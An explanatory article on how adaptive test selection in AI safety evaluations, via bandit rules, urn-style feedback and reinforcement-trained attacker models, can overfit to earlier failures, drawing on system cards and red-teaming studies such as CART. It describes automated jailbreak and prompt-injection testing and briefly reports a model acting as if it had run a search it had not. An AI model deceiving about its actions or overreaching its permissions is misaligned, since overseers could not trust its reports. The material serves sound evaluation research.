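# How Adaptive Test Prioritization Can Overfit Safety Evaluations to Past Findings

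## How evaluators choose what to test, and how the choice can mislead

Adaptive test prioritization uses the results of earlier tests to decide which tests to run next. Evaluators of AI systems rely on it because they cannot test everything. They focus new tests where earlier ones found failures, and they usually find more failures that way for the same budget. But repeatedly testing near past failures can lead to overfitting, in roughly the statistical sense. The resulting picture of the model fits the failures that testers have already found but may describe the rest of its behavior poorly.

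In a safety evaluation, evaluators run an AI system (the "target model") on chosen inputs to learn whether it does harmful things and how often. An input may be one question to a chatbot or a long conversation. For an agent, which can browse the web, edit files or send email, the input is a working environment with a task in it. A person or a second AI model (a "judge" or "grader") then decides whether the output counts as a failure.

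Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of inputs with a scoring rule. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make the target model fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its key advantage over benchmarks is that a red team can adapt its tests to the particular system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), in discussing how to compare attack success rates, notes that the distinction has become harder to draw now that much red teaming is automated, with one language model writing attacks on another.

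Evaluators can test only a sample of a model's possible inputs, and what they learn depends on how they choose that sample. Even a very large automated search can't cover every input. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports more than 700,000 GPU hours spent looking for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways around a model's safety training. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty words, most of them nonsense, and real prompts can run to thousands of words. An agent's files and tools multiply the possibilities, and a model may respond differently to the same prompt on two occasions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) accepts that developers may be unable to anticipate or observe every failure before release.

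### Fixed test sets and adaptive test policies

A test policy is the rule a person or program uses to decide which test to run next. With a fixed test set, the rule is to run every item on the list, whatever the results. Under an adaptive policy, the choice depends on earlier results, so the result of the tenth test can change which test is run eleventh.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both a fixed and an adaptive test. For its static jailbreak evaluation, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts and recorded how often the model refused. Its multi-turn evaluation used automated attackers that adjust their strategy during the conversation based on the model's answers. When the attackers get n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe assistance in all n.

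A fixed set of prompts can still reflect past findings. Attacker models wrote OpenAI's static prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI describes those models' lower scores as expected. In this case, attacks on one generation of models shape the tests for the next generation, rather than one test shaping the next.

### Regions and rates

Failures tend to cluster in failure regions, which are sets of related inputs or situations where the target model fails for the same reason. One example is the set of all tasks in which an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The boundaries between regions are partly a matter of judgment. One practical criterion, from Li and colleagues, is to count a failure as new if the mitigations for earlier failures would not address it.

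Evaluators who count failing prompts instead of the regions they fall in can badly misjudge how much they have found. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a method can score well on a raw count by finding many variants of the same jailbreak. They therefore require their search to produce varied prompts and find failures in all six of their threat categories.

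To say how often a model fails, an evaluator must first say on what. The reference distribution is the stated population of inputs about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. Ordinary use is a common choice, though someone worried about skilled attackers might reasonably pick another. Two rates then need separate names:

- Prevalence is the share of inputs from the reference distribution that end in failure.
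- The discovery rate is the share of the tests actually run that ended in failure.

When an evaluator draws tests at random from the reference distribution, the failure rate among those tests matches the rate across the distribution, apart from sampling noise. Adaptive policies are designed to select tests non-randomly, so the two rates can differ. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), who built a closed-loop red teaming system at Microsoft, state in *CART* that their results describe what the test policies discover, not how often failures occur in real deployments.

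Exploration means testing where little is known, and exploitation means testing where failures have already turned up. Exploitation is often sensible, because a developer who wants to repair a failure needs to know how far it extends, and only more tests of similar cases can show that. But both draw on the same limited number of tests, so each further test of a known weakness leaves one fewer for other areas.

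### A toy system

Suppose, as an invented example, that use of a target model falls into three categories, A, B and C, with the shares and failure rates in the table below. In C, the model fails on every input in one region, which covers 2% of the category's inputs, and on no others. An evaluator has 1,000 tests. After some early failures in A, the test policy assigns 900 tests to A and 50 each to B and C. The evaluator draws inputs at random within each category.

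| Category | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to prevalence | Tests run | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points | 900 | 180 |
| B | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points | 50 | 0.5 |
| C | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points | 50 | 1 |
| All | 100% | | 3.2% | 1,000 | 181.5 |

Prevalence is the average of the failure rates, weighted by use: 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.032, or 3.2%. The expected discovery rate for the same model weights the same failure rates by number of tests: (900 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.1815, or about 18%.

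Each test in C has a 98% chance of landing outside the failure region. The chance that all fifty do is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 0.36. So in more than a third of such runs, the evaluator finds no failures in C.

Suppose the evaluator had instead divided the 1,000 tests in proportion to use, with 100 for A, 600 for B and 300 for C. The expected number of failures would drop to 32, and the chance of missing C's region would drop to 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. The adaptive run finds five to six times as many failures, including about 180 from A instead of 20, which is an advantage if the worst harm is in A. But it is also roughly 150 times as likely to miss C's region.

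The toy system is kinder than reality. Its evaluator knows the categories and their shares of use, and has a judge that never errs.

### Three errors under one name

"Overfitting to past findings" can mean that tests stop reaching some failure regions, that the reported failure rate no longer reflects the rate in use, or that developers fix the model only where someone tested it. These errors have different causes and need different remedies. They correspond loosely to three requirements that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets for any inference from tests to deployment: enough tests to detect a difference that matters, test inputs that represent use, and robustness that extends beyond the tested items.

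**Missed regions.** In the toy run, evaluators have a 36% chance of never seeing C fail. Language is a real example of thin coverage. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), teams in a few jurisdictions write the standard red-teaming benchmarks in English, and the harms these benchmarks miss are concentrated in other languages and in non-Western settings. The initial choice of test categories can create such a gap without any feedback loop. Feedback can then preserve the gap, because a category that receives few tests produces few failures, so an adaptive policy will rarely test it again.

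*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits red teaming with finding vulnerabilities but also lists missed vulnerabilities among its challenges. Kaur calculates how much reassurance a clean result gives, using a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model never fails and two hypotheses about its true failure rate on such prompts, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. For fifty clean tests in C, with hypothesized rates of 2% and 1%, the same formula gives 0.60, so someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 38% chance.

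The toy evaluator reports a harm rate of 18% where prevalence is 3.2%, so the reported rate no longer describes use. As Kaur points out, a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester draws the sample, elicits the behavior, and scores it.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, show how much failure rates on hard cases can differ from those in ordinary use. On a benchmark of difficult past conversations, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07%. Both figures can be right because the first covers hard past cases and the second covers a sample of all conversations. But the two rates moved in opposite directions between GPT-5.5 and Sol. The benchmark rate fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, while the forecast for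 ordinary traffic rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The benchmark change is probably too small to mean anything, but a reader who saw only that result would not have known about the increase in the forecast. OpenAI warns beside the benchmark scores that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method behind the forecast on several releases. They took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the results. They compared this with testing the new model on prompts that had previously induced misbehavior, using each approach to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common after release. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted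 the direction correctly 92% of the time and the past failures 54%, little better than chance. This is the most direct evidence that past failures can be a poor guide even to the direction of change.

Representative sampling also has limits. For one misbehavior, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. A representative sample can also miss rare failures entirely. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

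**Repairs may cover only what was tested.** Suppose the developer in the toy example reads the report and removes every failure in A. Repeating the 900/50/50 run then gives 1.5 expected failures, and the discovery rate drops from 18% to 0.15%, or by more than 99%. Prevalence drops from 3.2% to 1.2%, or by about 62%. The repair is worthwhile, but the improvement is much smaller than the drop in discovery rate implies. If training instead fixed only the 180 or so prompts that had failed, the model would pass all of them on a retest, but prevalence would stay close to 3.2%.

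Wei and colleagues say it is difficult to tell broad security improvement from "overfitting to a known suite". Developers sometimes acknowledge this difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and explains that the test and training items came from the same data. The scores therefore do not show how the model handles new attacks.

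Often the evidence doesn't show whether a repair is broad or narrow. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant, running without its external biological classifiers, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. Either kind of repair would produce that result, and only requests from outside the task can distinguish them. OpenAI had used a check of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, taking half of its static jailbreak prompts from an attacker that had generated no training data.

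### Why one number cannot reveal both errors

The toy run overstates the overall failure rate more than fivefold, and it may have missed a whole failure region. The evaluation erred on the side of caution only for the overall rate, though the overstatement may make it seem cautious throughout.

The headline discovery rate also doesn't show whether a run reached C's region. Its expected value is 18.05% when all fifty tests miss the region and about 18.2% when at least one hits it. That difference is much smaller than the chance variation from the 900 tests in A, which has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. An evaluator who knows each category's share of use can reweight the results to bring the estimate closer to 3.2%. But if the run missed the region, C contributes zero to the weighted sum, and the estimate is about 2.6%, which is too low.

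## How early findings decide where later tests go

In the toy system, a few early failures in category A led to 900 of the 1,000 tests going there. Nobody has to plan such a split. It can emerge from a rule that settles one test at a time, in a loop like this:

1. Record the result of the latest test.
2. Score each category from its record so far, for example by the share of its tests that ended in failure.
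3. Use the scores to choose a category for the next test.
4. Run a test in that category and have the judge mark it.
5. Update that category's record and return to step 2.

Step 5 changes only the tested category's record. Every other category keeps its old score, however wrong, until the rule selects it again, which depends on that score.

### Four rules for choosing a category

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In safety testing, each category is a machine, and a payout is a failure by the target model. There are four standard rules:

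- Greedy choice takes the category with the highest estimated failure rate.
- Epsilon-greedy does the same most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks a category at random.
- Upper confidence bounds (UCB) add a bonus to each category's observed failure rate and take the highest total. A common bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of tests so far and n is the number in that category, so little-tested categories get more.
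- Thompson sampling draws one plausible failure rate at random for each category, based on the results so far, and takes the category with the highest draw.

The choice of rule affects results, but not consistently. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used epsilon-greedy and UCB to choose among attack styles on six target models. On one benchmark, epsilon-greedy did better on five of the six models when the attacker had one attempt. With ten attempts, UCB did better on three, worse on one and the same on two.

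A minimal case with two categories, A and B, shows how the rules differ. An evaluator starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. They run one test in each category, and the model fails in A and passes in B.

After f failures and p passes, the evaluator's belief about a category's failure rate is a Beta(f + 1, p + 1) distribution, with mean (f + 1) / (f + p + 2). That gives Beta(2, 1) for A, with a mean of 2/3, and Beta(1, 2) for B, with a mean of 1/3. A greedy evaluator therefore tests A next.

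Thompson sampling picks B whenever B's random draw is higher than A's. A's draw has density 2a, and the chance that B's draw exceeds a given value a is (1 − a)². Integrating 2a(1 − a)² from 0 to 1 gives a 1/6 chance of picking B.

This result can also be derived without calculus. Beta(2, 1) is the distribution of the larger of two uniform random numbers, and Beta(1, 2) is the distribution of the smaller. If A and B each get two such numbers, B wins only if its smaller number exceeds A's larger one, which means B must hold the two highest of the four. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two, and only one of them is B's, so B wins with probability 1/6.

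The 1/6 is also the probability, on this evidence, that B's true failure rate is higher. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that the method always picks each option with the probability that it is the best one.

| Rule | Third test | When B gets another test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, raw failure rates | A | Never |
| Greedy, Beta means | A | If A's mean falls below 1/3, as it does after four passes in a row |
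| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | A, with 95% probability | With at least 5% probability on every test |
| UCB | A | By the seventh test, even if A fails every time |
| Thompson sampling | A, with 5/6 probability | With the current probability that B has the higher failure rate |

In the first row, testing never leaves A, because B's observed rate stays at zero without further tests and A's can never return to zero. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves the general result that if only one option yields a reward in the first round of single trials, greedy choice stays with it forever. More starting data does not reliably prevent this. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise in which greedy choice can permanently abandon the better of two options even after several trials of each. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina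 and Slivkins, 2026) describes such failures as typical rather than worst-case.

### Why a good bandit rule neglects quiet categories

Thompson sampling does not fully solve the problem. It never rules a category out, but the chance that it returns to one shrinks quickly as that category passes more tests. Suppose that A fails 20% of the time, that the evaluator has tested it enough to be sure of this, and that a second category has passed all m of its tests. The chance that the second category gets the next test is then 0.8^(m+1), which is 64% after one pass, about 9% after ten and about 1% after twenty.

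If the second category keeps passing, Thompson sampling gives it about 24 of the first 1,000 tests and about 34 of the first 10,000. If that category is C from the toy system, where the model fails on only 2% of inputs, Thompson sampling has about a 62% chance of finding no failures in C after 1,000 total tests and about a 50% chance after 10,000. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and two categories gives C about 50 of the first 1,000 tests and about 500 of the first 10,000, so its chance of finding no failures there drops from about 36% to almost zero.

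Safety evaluation reverses the usual ranking of Thompson sampling above epsilon-greedy. Russo and colleagues criticize epsilon-greedy for failing to "write off" options that are very unlikely to be best. In their example, a gambler has won 600 of 1,000 plays on one machine, 400 of 1,000 on another and 2 of 5 on a third. Thompson sampling plays the three machines with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%, while epsilon-greedy spends as many exploratory plays on the second machine as on the uncertain third. The plays on the second machine are wasted for a gambler, but a safety evaluator still has reason to test a category that fails less often than another. Epsilon-greedy's random share sets a minimum rate of testing for every such category.

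Bandit researchers measure a rule for choosing tests by its regret, which here is the number of extra failures the evaluator would have found by always testing the most failure-prone category. Banihashem and colleagues note that under the best rules, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Every test in a category that fails less often adds to regret, so a rule can keep regret this low only if it nearly stops testing those categories.

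A method that performs well on average can also do badly in individual runs. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that rules optimized for average regret have a heavy-tailed regret distribution, so a few runs go very badly. An evaluator who runs one test campaign before a release gets one draw from that distribution. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), changing the order of the tests moved Thompson sampling's success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points.

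### The urn model

The best-known analysis of this kind of feedback comes from policing. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur, and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods in Oakland. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to explain why.

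A simple model of predictive policing uses an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only police officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same color. The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

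Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. If 70% of the balls in the urn are red, the officer spends 70% of days in A, and about 70% of discovered crimes come from A. The new data match the 70%, as they would match any other share. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely, so in one run out of five the officer ends up spending more than 90% of days in one area, even though both have the same crime rate.

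If the rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B, a system that learned the true rates would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. The urn instead converges, with probability 1, to sending the officer only to B. This happens because a visit to B is more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, and each ball added for B makes another visit there more likely. With crime rates λ and ball counts n, A's expected share of new balls is λ_A n_A / (λ_A n_A + λ_B n_B), but it should be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

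That describes the limit, which can take very long to reach. A rough calculation that ignores chance variation suggests that an urn starting with one ball of each color needs about 10^11 black balls before B gets ten times as many visits as A. With rates of 1% and 20%, it needs about eleven. So the starting balls and early luck decide the split over any realistic budget when the categories are nearly equal, but one category dominates almost immediately when they differ greatly.

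Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round, to imitate a system trained only on recent data. Based on the estimated crime rates, police should have gone to the busier area 56.7% of the time, but the model converged on sending them there 100% of the time.

Real police forces also receive reports from residents, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the model and found that they reduce the runaway feedback but don't eliminate it. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, their formula gives A 46.4% of visits when the areas' rates are 10% and 11%, close to the correct 47.6%. When the rates are 1% and 20%, the quieter area gets about 2.5% of visits instead of 4.8%. The relative error is largest for the area that already gets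 the least attention.

Their correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the second draw has the other color. This discards 90% of the discoveries from an area that gets 90% of the visits, but only 10% from an area that gets 10%. The chance of adding a red ball becomes the red share times λ_A times the black share, and the chance of adding a black ball becomes the black share times λ_B times the red share. The shares cancel in the ratio of these chances, which leaves λ_A to λ_B, so the urn converges on the true proportions. In their simulations, filtering PredPol's input data this way moved its predictions to around the correct proportions, though they remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues point out that one could instead keep every discovery and weight it by the inverse of the visiting rate, as survey statisticians do when they sample some groups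 more heavily than others.

The proof assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in every area they visit. In testing, a judge that recognizes failures better in English than in Swahili would violate the same assumption, and the corrected urn would then send too few tests to Swahili.

### Where testing differs from policing

The analogy with model testing holds in one central respect, which is that evaluators also find failures only where they test and use those failures to decide where to test more. Seed cases and earlier reports can serve as the starting balls.

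But the urn keeps only a count of discoveries, while an evaluator usually records passes as well. Dividing failures by tests shows that a category with 30 failures in 300 tests has the same failure rate as one with 3 in 30. The Beta update accounts for passes automatically, because each one lowers the category's expected failure rate. A test policy driven by raw failure counts would behave much like the urn, whereas Thompson sampling has the milder problem of running too few tests in categories with few observed failures. Greedy choice also tends to drop a category just after an unlucky run of passes, which leaves its estimated failure rate too low.

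Another difference makes the loop stronger in AI testing. In the urn model, an area's crime rate stays the same however often the officer visits. In automated red teaming, an attacker model often reads the earlier results in a category before it writes the next test there. Testing a category more then produces better attacks as well as more of them, which can raise the failure rate per test. Dividing failures by the number of tests doesn't remove that effect.

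Predictive policing and safety testing also have different goals. Ensign and colleagues want patrols allocated in proportion to crime. Applied to testing, that rule would give a category with a 1% failure rate one-twentieth as many tests as one with a 20% rate, even if the evaluator knew both rates exactly. An evaluator looking for rare but catastrophic failures might want nearly the opposite allocation.

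### CART, an adaptive test policy at scale

Microsoft's Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming (CART, September 2026) is a detailed public example of such a loop. One model, the Challenger, writes each test. The target model answers, or acts in a sandbox with simulated tools, and a third model, the Judge, scores the result. Each round has seven steps: read past results, choose a risk category and a testing strategy, fetch a related benchmark case if there is one, write the test, run it, judge it, and save the score for the next round.

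Zhang and colleagues use 12 risk categories, including hallucination, prompt injection, excessive refusal and permission creep, in which an agent takes on more authority than its task needs. CART first runs a test in each category as a reconnaissance pass, then switches to Thompson sampling with the Beta update described above. Every fourth round follows a separate schedule that starts from a benchmark case.

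In the remaining rounds, CART enters a "weakness pursuit" mode with probability 0.55. This setting mainly affects which testing strategies are available. It does not split the rounds into 55% exploitation and 45% exploration, because the fallback mode also uses a sampled category. The Beta rule also counts failures regardless of severity, so a category with many mild failures will usually be chosen over one with a few severe ones.

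If reconnaissance finds nothing, the Beta rule gives each of the 12 categories an equal chance, about 8%, of being tested next. If the next test then fails, its category's chance rises to about 19%. Zhang and colleagues describe a 99-round run that began this way, with 12 clean reconnaissance rounds and a first failure in round 13. Two categories received 58 of the 87 rounds after reconnaissance, compared with the 14 or 15 they would have received under an even split. The other ten categories shared the remaining 29, so they averaged about four tests each, including reconnaissance. A category that fails 20% of the time has a 41% chance of passing four tests in a row.

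The main experiments covered seven target models, four of them American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.3) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6). Claude was always the Challenger and Gemini the Judge. The benchmark cases came in three families:

| Family | Benchmark cases | Rounds per run | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 76 | 1,000 | Cases from security and threat frameworks |
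| JAH | 760 | 1,000 | Established benchmarks on harmful requests and refusals |
| Agentic | 3,254 | 3,200 | Tool use and instructions hidden in outside content |

CART was compared with static replay, which sends the stored benchmark prompts to the target unchanged. CART had a higher discovery rate and average risk score in all three families, for every target with a baseline. For GLM on the JAH cases, the discovery rate was 15.07 points higher. The gap was largest on the agentic cases, where static replay found almost nothing.

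The agentic runs were also concentrated in one category, the registration of malicious tools, which dominated both the tests and the failures. The other agentic categories had fewer tests but still produced failures. Zhang and colleagues say that the policy found a productive weakness and then spent more of its budget on variants of it. They describe the resulting chart as "a prioritised vulnerability map rather than an estimate of real-world prevalence" and give the same warning about their results as a whole.

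The JAH results are most relevant to the question of missed regions when broken down by the capability each test exercised. For tool governance, which means using tools only within their intended scope, static replay of unchanged prompts found some risk in all seven targets. CART found more failures overall, but its average risk score for tool governance was exactly zero for four of the targets (Gemini, Claude, Kimi and GPT). Zhang and colleagues caution that a zero does not show that the capability is safe. They give no sample sizes for these figures, so each zero may come from only a few CART tests, and the two methods used different tests. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a search that was productive elsewhere had tested this area thinly.

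### What CART's gains do and don't measure

The gains over static replay cannot be credited to adaptive allocation alone, because CART also has a capable model rewrite every test, vary the setting and build on earlier responses. A run that kept the same Challenger but cycled through the categories would separate the effect of allocation from the effects of these other differences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate the contribution of each component.

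Their role experiment suggests that test writing matters a great deal. They kept Kimi as the target on the Frontier cases and paired each of the seven models as Challenger with each of the seven as Judge, for 49 runs. The discovery rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, although the target and the allocation rule never changed. It averaged 57.8% with GPT as Challenger and 12.7% with Gemini. The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation, the choice of Judge for 5.6% and the pairing for the remaining 20.5%. Each pairing had only one run, so the last figure includes chance variation.

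Most of this variation does not seem to come from bad marking. Six other models reviewed 282 judgments from a run in which Kimi played all three roles, and they agreed with the pass or fail verdict 98.9% of the time, though seeing the original judgments may have influenced them.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the discovery rate stabilizes in longer runs. With GPT as Challenger and Kimi as target, the average rate across the seven Judges was 57.73% after 225 cases and 57.83% after 285. I put limited weight on this result.

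A cumulative rate changes less as cases accumulate, regardless of how the search behaves. If the last 60 cases had failed at a rate ten points higher than the rest, the cumulative rate would have risen by only about two points. The seven curves also settled at very different levels, from 27.7% to 77.0%. A stable rate can also be far from the prevalence. The toy evaluator's 900/50/50 split gives a discovery rate of about 18% at any budget, while prevalence remains 3.2%.

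### Allocation on its own

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) provide the comparison that CART lacks. They recorded 824 runs of an airline customer-service agent on 70 scenarios and then replayed the recordings under several allocation rules. Every rule drew on the same tests, so only the allocation differed. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a simple lookup to 5 for an irreversible action.

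With a budget of 50 tests, uniform allocation found 25% of the weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found. An epsilon-greedy rule based on failure rates alone found 66%, and Thompson sampling with the impact weights and some information about each scenario found 86%. So adaptive allocation alone can produce a large gain, at least when the budget is small. With 700 tests, uniform allocation reached 81% and the adaptive rules nearly 100%.

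Much of the gain came from avoiding the 24 scenarios in which the agent never failed. Thompson sampling used 2.8% of its 50 tests on them, against 34% for uniform allocation. But each scenario had only 6 to 17 recorded runs, and an agent that fails one time in twenty has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so some of the tests that looked wasted may have been in scenarios with failures nobody had yet seen. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few tests should be read "only as unexamined by this allocation policy at this budget", not as verified safe.

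They also note that spreading tests more widely can be better for estimating average accuracy. Adaptive allocation can also work for that kind of goal if it targets uncertainty instead of failures. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), adaptive rules reduced the uncertainty of an estimate faster than cycling through the prompts in order, on all but one dataset. Greedy choice did slightly better than Thompson sampling there.

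## How automated attackers settle on what has worked

In automated red teaming, once a test policy has picked a category, another language model, the attacker, usually writes the tests. Researchers can train the attacker on the results of its own earlier tests. This training makes attackers much more successful, but it also tends to narrow them to a few kinds of test, so thousands of tests in a category may include only a handful of different ones.

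### Why training on success narrows an attacker

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The attacker writes a test, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the training program adjusts the attacker so that rewarded tests become more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the target fails and 0 otherwise.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write a group of tests for the same harmful request and compares each one with the group average. Test i gets the advantage

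A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 tests succeed, the mean is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely.

The formula has no term for variety. Another success of a familiar kind receives the same reward as the first success of a new kind, and an approach the attacker has never tried receives none. If all 16 tests succeed, every advantage is zero, so an attacker with one reliable approach gets no training signal to find a second.

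Repeated training updates compound small differences in success rate. Suppose, to simplify, that after each round the attacker writes each kind of test in proportion to its share of the last round's successes. It starts with equal numbers of two kinds, one succeeding 40% of the time and the other 30%. The more successful kind makes up 57% of tests after one round, 95% after ten and 99.9% after 24. The target would still fail on 30% of the second kind, but the attacker has almost stopped writing them. This is the urn model with kinds of test as colors, except that each round replaces all the balls, so one color dominates much sooner. Real training changes the attacker more gradually, and most methods also slow the narrowing by penalizing drift from the original model.

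### Three training runs

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker in three separate runs and measured how varied its tests were after every update. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, both small open-weight models. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks. The runs used co-training, so Tava also trained the target. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round had two attacker updates followed by one update that trained the target to refuse attacks that had just worked.

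The measure of spread uses text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way.

After each update, the attacker wrote eight tests for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not seen in training. For each request b, Tava averaged the distance over all pairs of valid tests to get d_b(u), the spread after update u. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares this with the spread of the untrained attacker:

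ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

The sums include every request with at least two valid tests from both attackers, which was 25 of the 26 requests. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it.

Before training, Tava fixed a criterion for calling diversity reduced. ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and first-attempt success against the original target had to have risen by at least ten percentage points. Further conditions guarded against a broken attacker or a target that refused harmless requests. Tava checked the criterion every four rounds:

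| Round | Run | ADR (95% interval) | Length-matched ADR | First-attempt success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.29 | 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.86 | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 0.99 | 35% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.755 | 92% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.89 | 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 0.99 | 58% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 85% |
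| 12 | 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 58% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. By then the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread. Their first attempts had succeeded on at most one of the 26 requests at the start, and on 15 to 22 by round 12. An evaluator who tracked only the discovery rate would have seen steady improvement.

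The decline was not steady. In Run 1, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in Run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second. Only Run 3 started near 1 and fell from there. A diversity check early in a campaign can therefore mislead even about the direction of change. Single readings were noisy later too. In Run 1, ADR rose from 0.66 back to 0.83 within two updates.

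Part of the drop comes from longer texts. Even before training, long tests were closer to each other than short ones were, and by the end the average test was 1.2 to 2.1 times its original length. Tava added a length-matched version that compares only pairs of similar length. It gives a smaller loss of 28% to 32%, with intervals that extend above 0.75 but stay below 1. Length-matched ADR in Run 3 was 0.99 at round 8, so on this measure nearly all of that run's decline came in the last four rounds. The matching is imperfect because the longest length band has no upper limit, and most of the later tests in Runs 1 and 3 fell into it.

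The stopping point was not fixed in advance either. Tava ended the runs partly for budget reasons and partly after seeing checkpoints where all three intervals were below 0.75. Stopping when a fluctuating measure looks low makes its final value look lower than it should. This probably affects the size of the loss more than whether there was one. Spread also fell, to between 66% and 69% of its starting level, in the much larger set of tests that the attackers wrote during training for 96 other requests.

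The cause of the narrowing is less certain, because every run used the same recipe. Tava had no run with a fixed target, none without the four techniques used to stabilize training, and none with a remedy for the narrowing. Success and spread moved in opposite directions across the checkpoints, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91, but both changed with the number of updates, so the correlations can't show that one caused the other.

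### The earlier result, and what narrowing costs

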